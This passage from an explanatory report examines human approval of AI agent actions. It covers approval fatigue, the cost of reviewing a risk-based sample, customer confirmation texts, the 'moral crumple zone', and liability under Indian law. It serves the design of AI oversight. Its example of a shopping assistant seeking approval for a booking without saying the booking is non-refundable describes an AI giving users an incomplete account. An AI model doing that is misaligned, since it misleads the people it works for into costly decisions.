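Many of these users eventually stop approving each step. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code approve all of its own actions in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% among people who had used it for around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving every action to watching and stepping in. This works better for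 a programmer, who can usually restore an earlier version of the code, than for a duty manager, who may learn of a mistake only when a passenger reaches the gate without a ticket.

Approval fatigue also came up in Mohanty's interviews about agents in India. It is a particular risk for a company that adds an approval step after every incident. Each new step seems reasonable by itself, but as the steps accumulate, staff learn to click through them quickly.

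### The arithmetic of review

If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and a person spends 30 seconds checking each one, the checking would take about 83 hours a day, or twelve people working seven hours each. At ₹250 an hour, that would cost about ₹7.6 million a year. Checking only the riskiest 2%, or 200 actions, would take an hour and forty minutes a day and cost about ₹152,000 a year.

The saving is worthwhile only if the riskiest 2% of actions contains most of the harm. In the table below, 10 of the 10,000 actions are harmful and 8 of those are in the riskiest 2%. Reviewers catch 40% of the harmful actions they see if they spend 30 seconds on each action, and 80% if they spend two minutes. These figures are invented.

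| What the staff check | Time per action | Hours per day | Harmful actions caught, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 30 seconds | 83 | 4 |
| The riskiest 2% | 30 seconds | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| The riskiest 2% | 2 minutes | 6.7 | 6.4 |

On these assumptions, one careful person reviewing a short list catches more than twelve hurried people reviewing a long one, as long as more than half of the harmful actions are on the short list.

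The travel seller could draw up the list of actions that need human sign-off without a sophisticated model. Most of an agent's actions are searches, which can do little harm unless the results leave the company. The seller could hold all cancellations, refunds above a certain amount, and emails with an identity document attached for sign-off. It should also check a random sample of the other actions to find out what the list is missing. Checking a hundred of these a day would take another 50 minutes.

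The customer is sometimes the best reviewer. Before cancelling a ticket, the agent could text the passenger, "We are about to cancel your flight to Pune. Reply NO to stop." The passenger would know immediately if the agent had picked the wrong person, whereas a clerk would have to compare two records to notice. The Reserve Bank already applies this idea to recurring card payments by requiring the bank to warn the customer 24 hours before taking the money. On the night of a storm, the seller might be able to wait only ten minutes for a reply, and some passengers would be asleep, so the seller could have a clerk check the cancellations that got no reply.

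### Who gets the blame

Human approval can also provide someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this a "moral crumple zone", in a paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator can end up absorbing the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

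In India, an employee's approval would not protect the travel seller from customers' claims. The seller would still owe them the service they paid for, and any penalty from the Board would fall on the seller, since a clerk who approves emails is not a Data Fiduciary. But the seller could discipline or dismiss the clerk, who may have had nine seconds for each decision. A company that wants to know whether its reviewers had a fair chance to check what they approved should record how long each approval took and what the screen showed.

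Approval may matter more in disputes between companies. Suppose the vendor's contract requires the seller to review all cancellations. If the vendor's tool returns the wrong booking and the seller's clerk approves the cancellation, the vendor will say that the clerk caused the loss. The seller could reply that the clerk saw only what the tool displayed. A sign-off step might prevent some errors but weaken the seller's claim against the vendor over the rest. The seller could avoid this if the contract states that approval does not waive the vendor's responsibility for faults in its tools.

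Sign-off could also change how the DPDP Act treats the passport email. Without sign-off, the disclosure looks accidental because nobody at the seller intended to send the file. If a clerk had seen the attachment and pressed "send", the seller would find it much harder to argue that the disclosure was accidental. The traveller could still complain that the seller used her data without a lawful ground and that the disclosure was unauthorised because the hotel had no need for the file, and the seller would then have to defend the clerk's decision as well as its software.

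Sign-off shifts responsibility most onto consumers who use their own agents. A shopping assistant might ask, "Book this room for ₹8,000?" without mentioning that the booking is non-refundable. If the user says yes and enters a code, the bank has followed the authentication directions and owes no compensation under them. The assistant's operator will say that the user approved the purchase. Whether that argument is fair depends on what the assistant showed the user, but the directions cover the customer's credentials, not how an agent describes a purchase.
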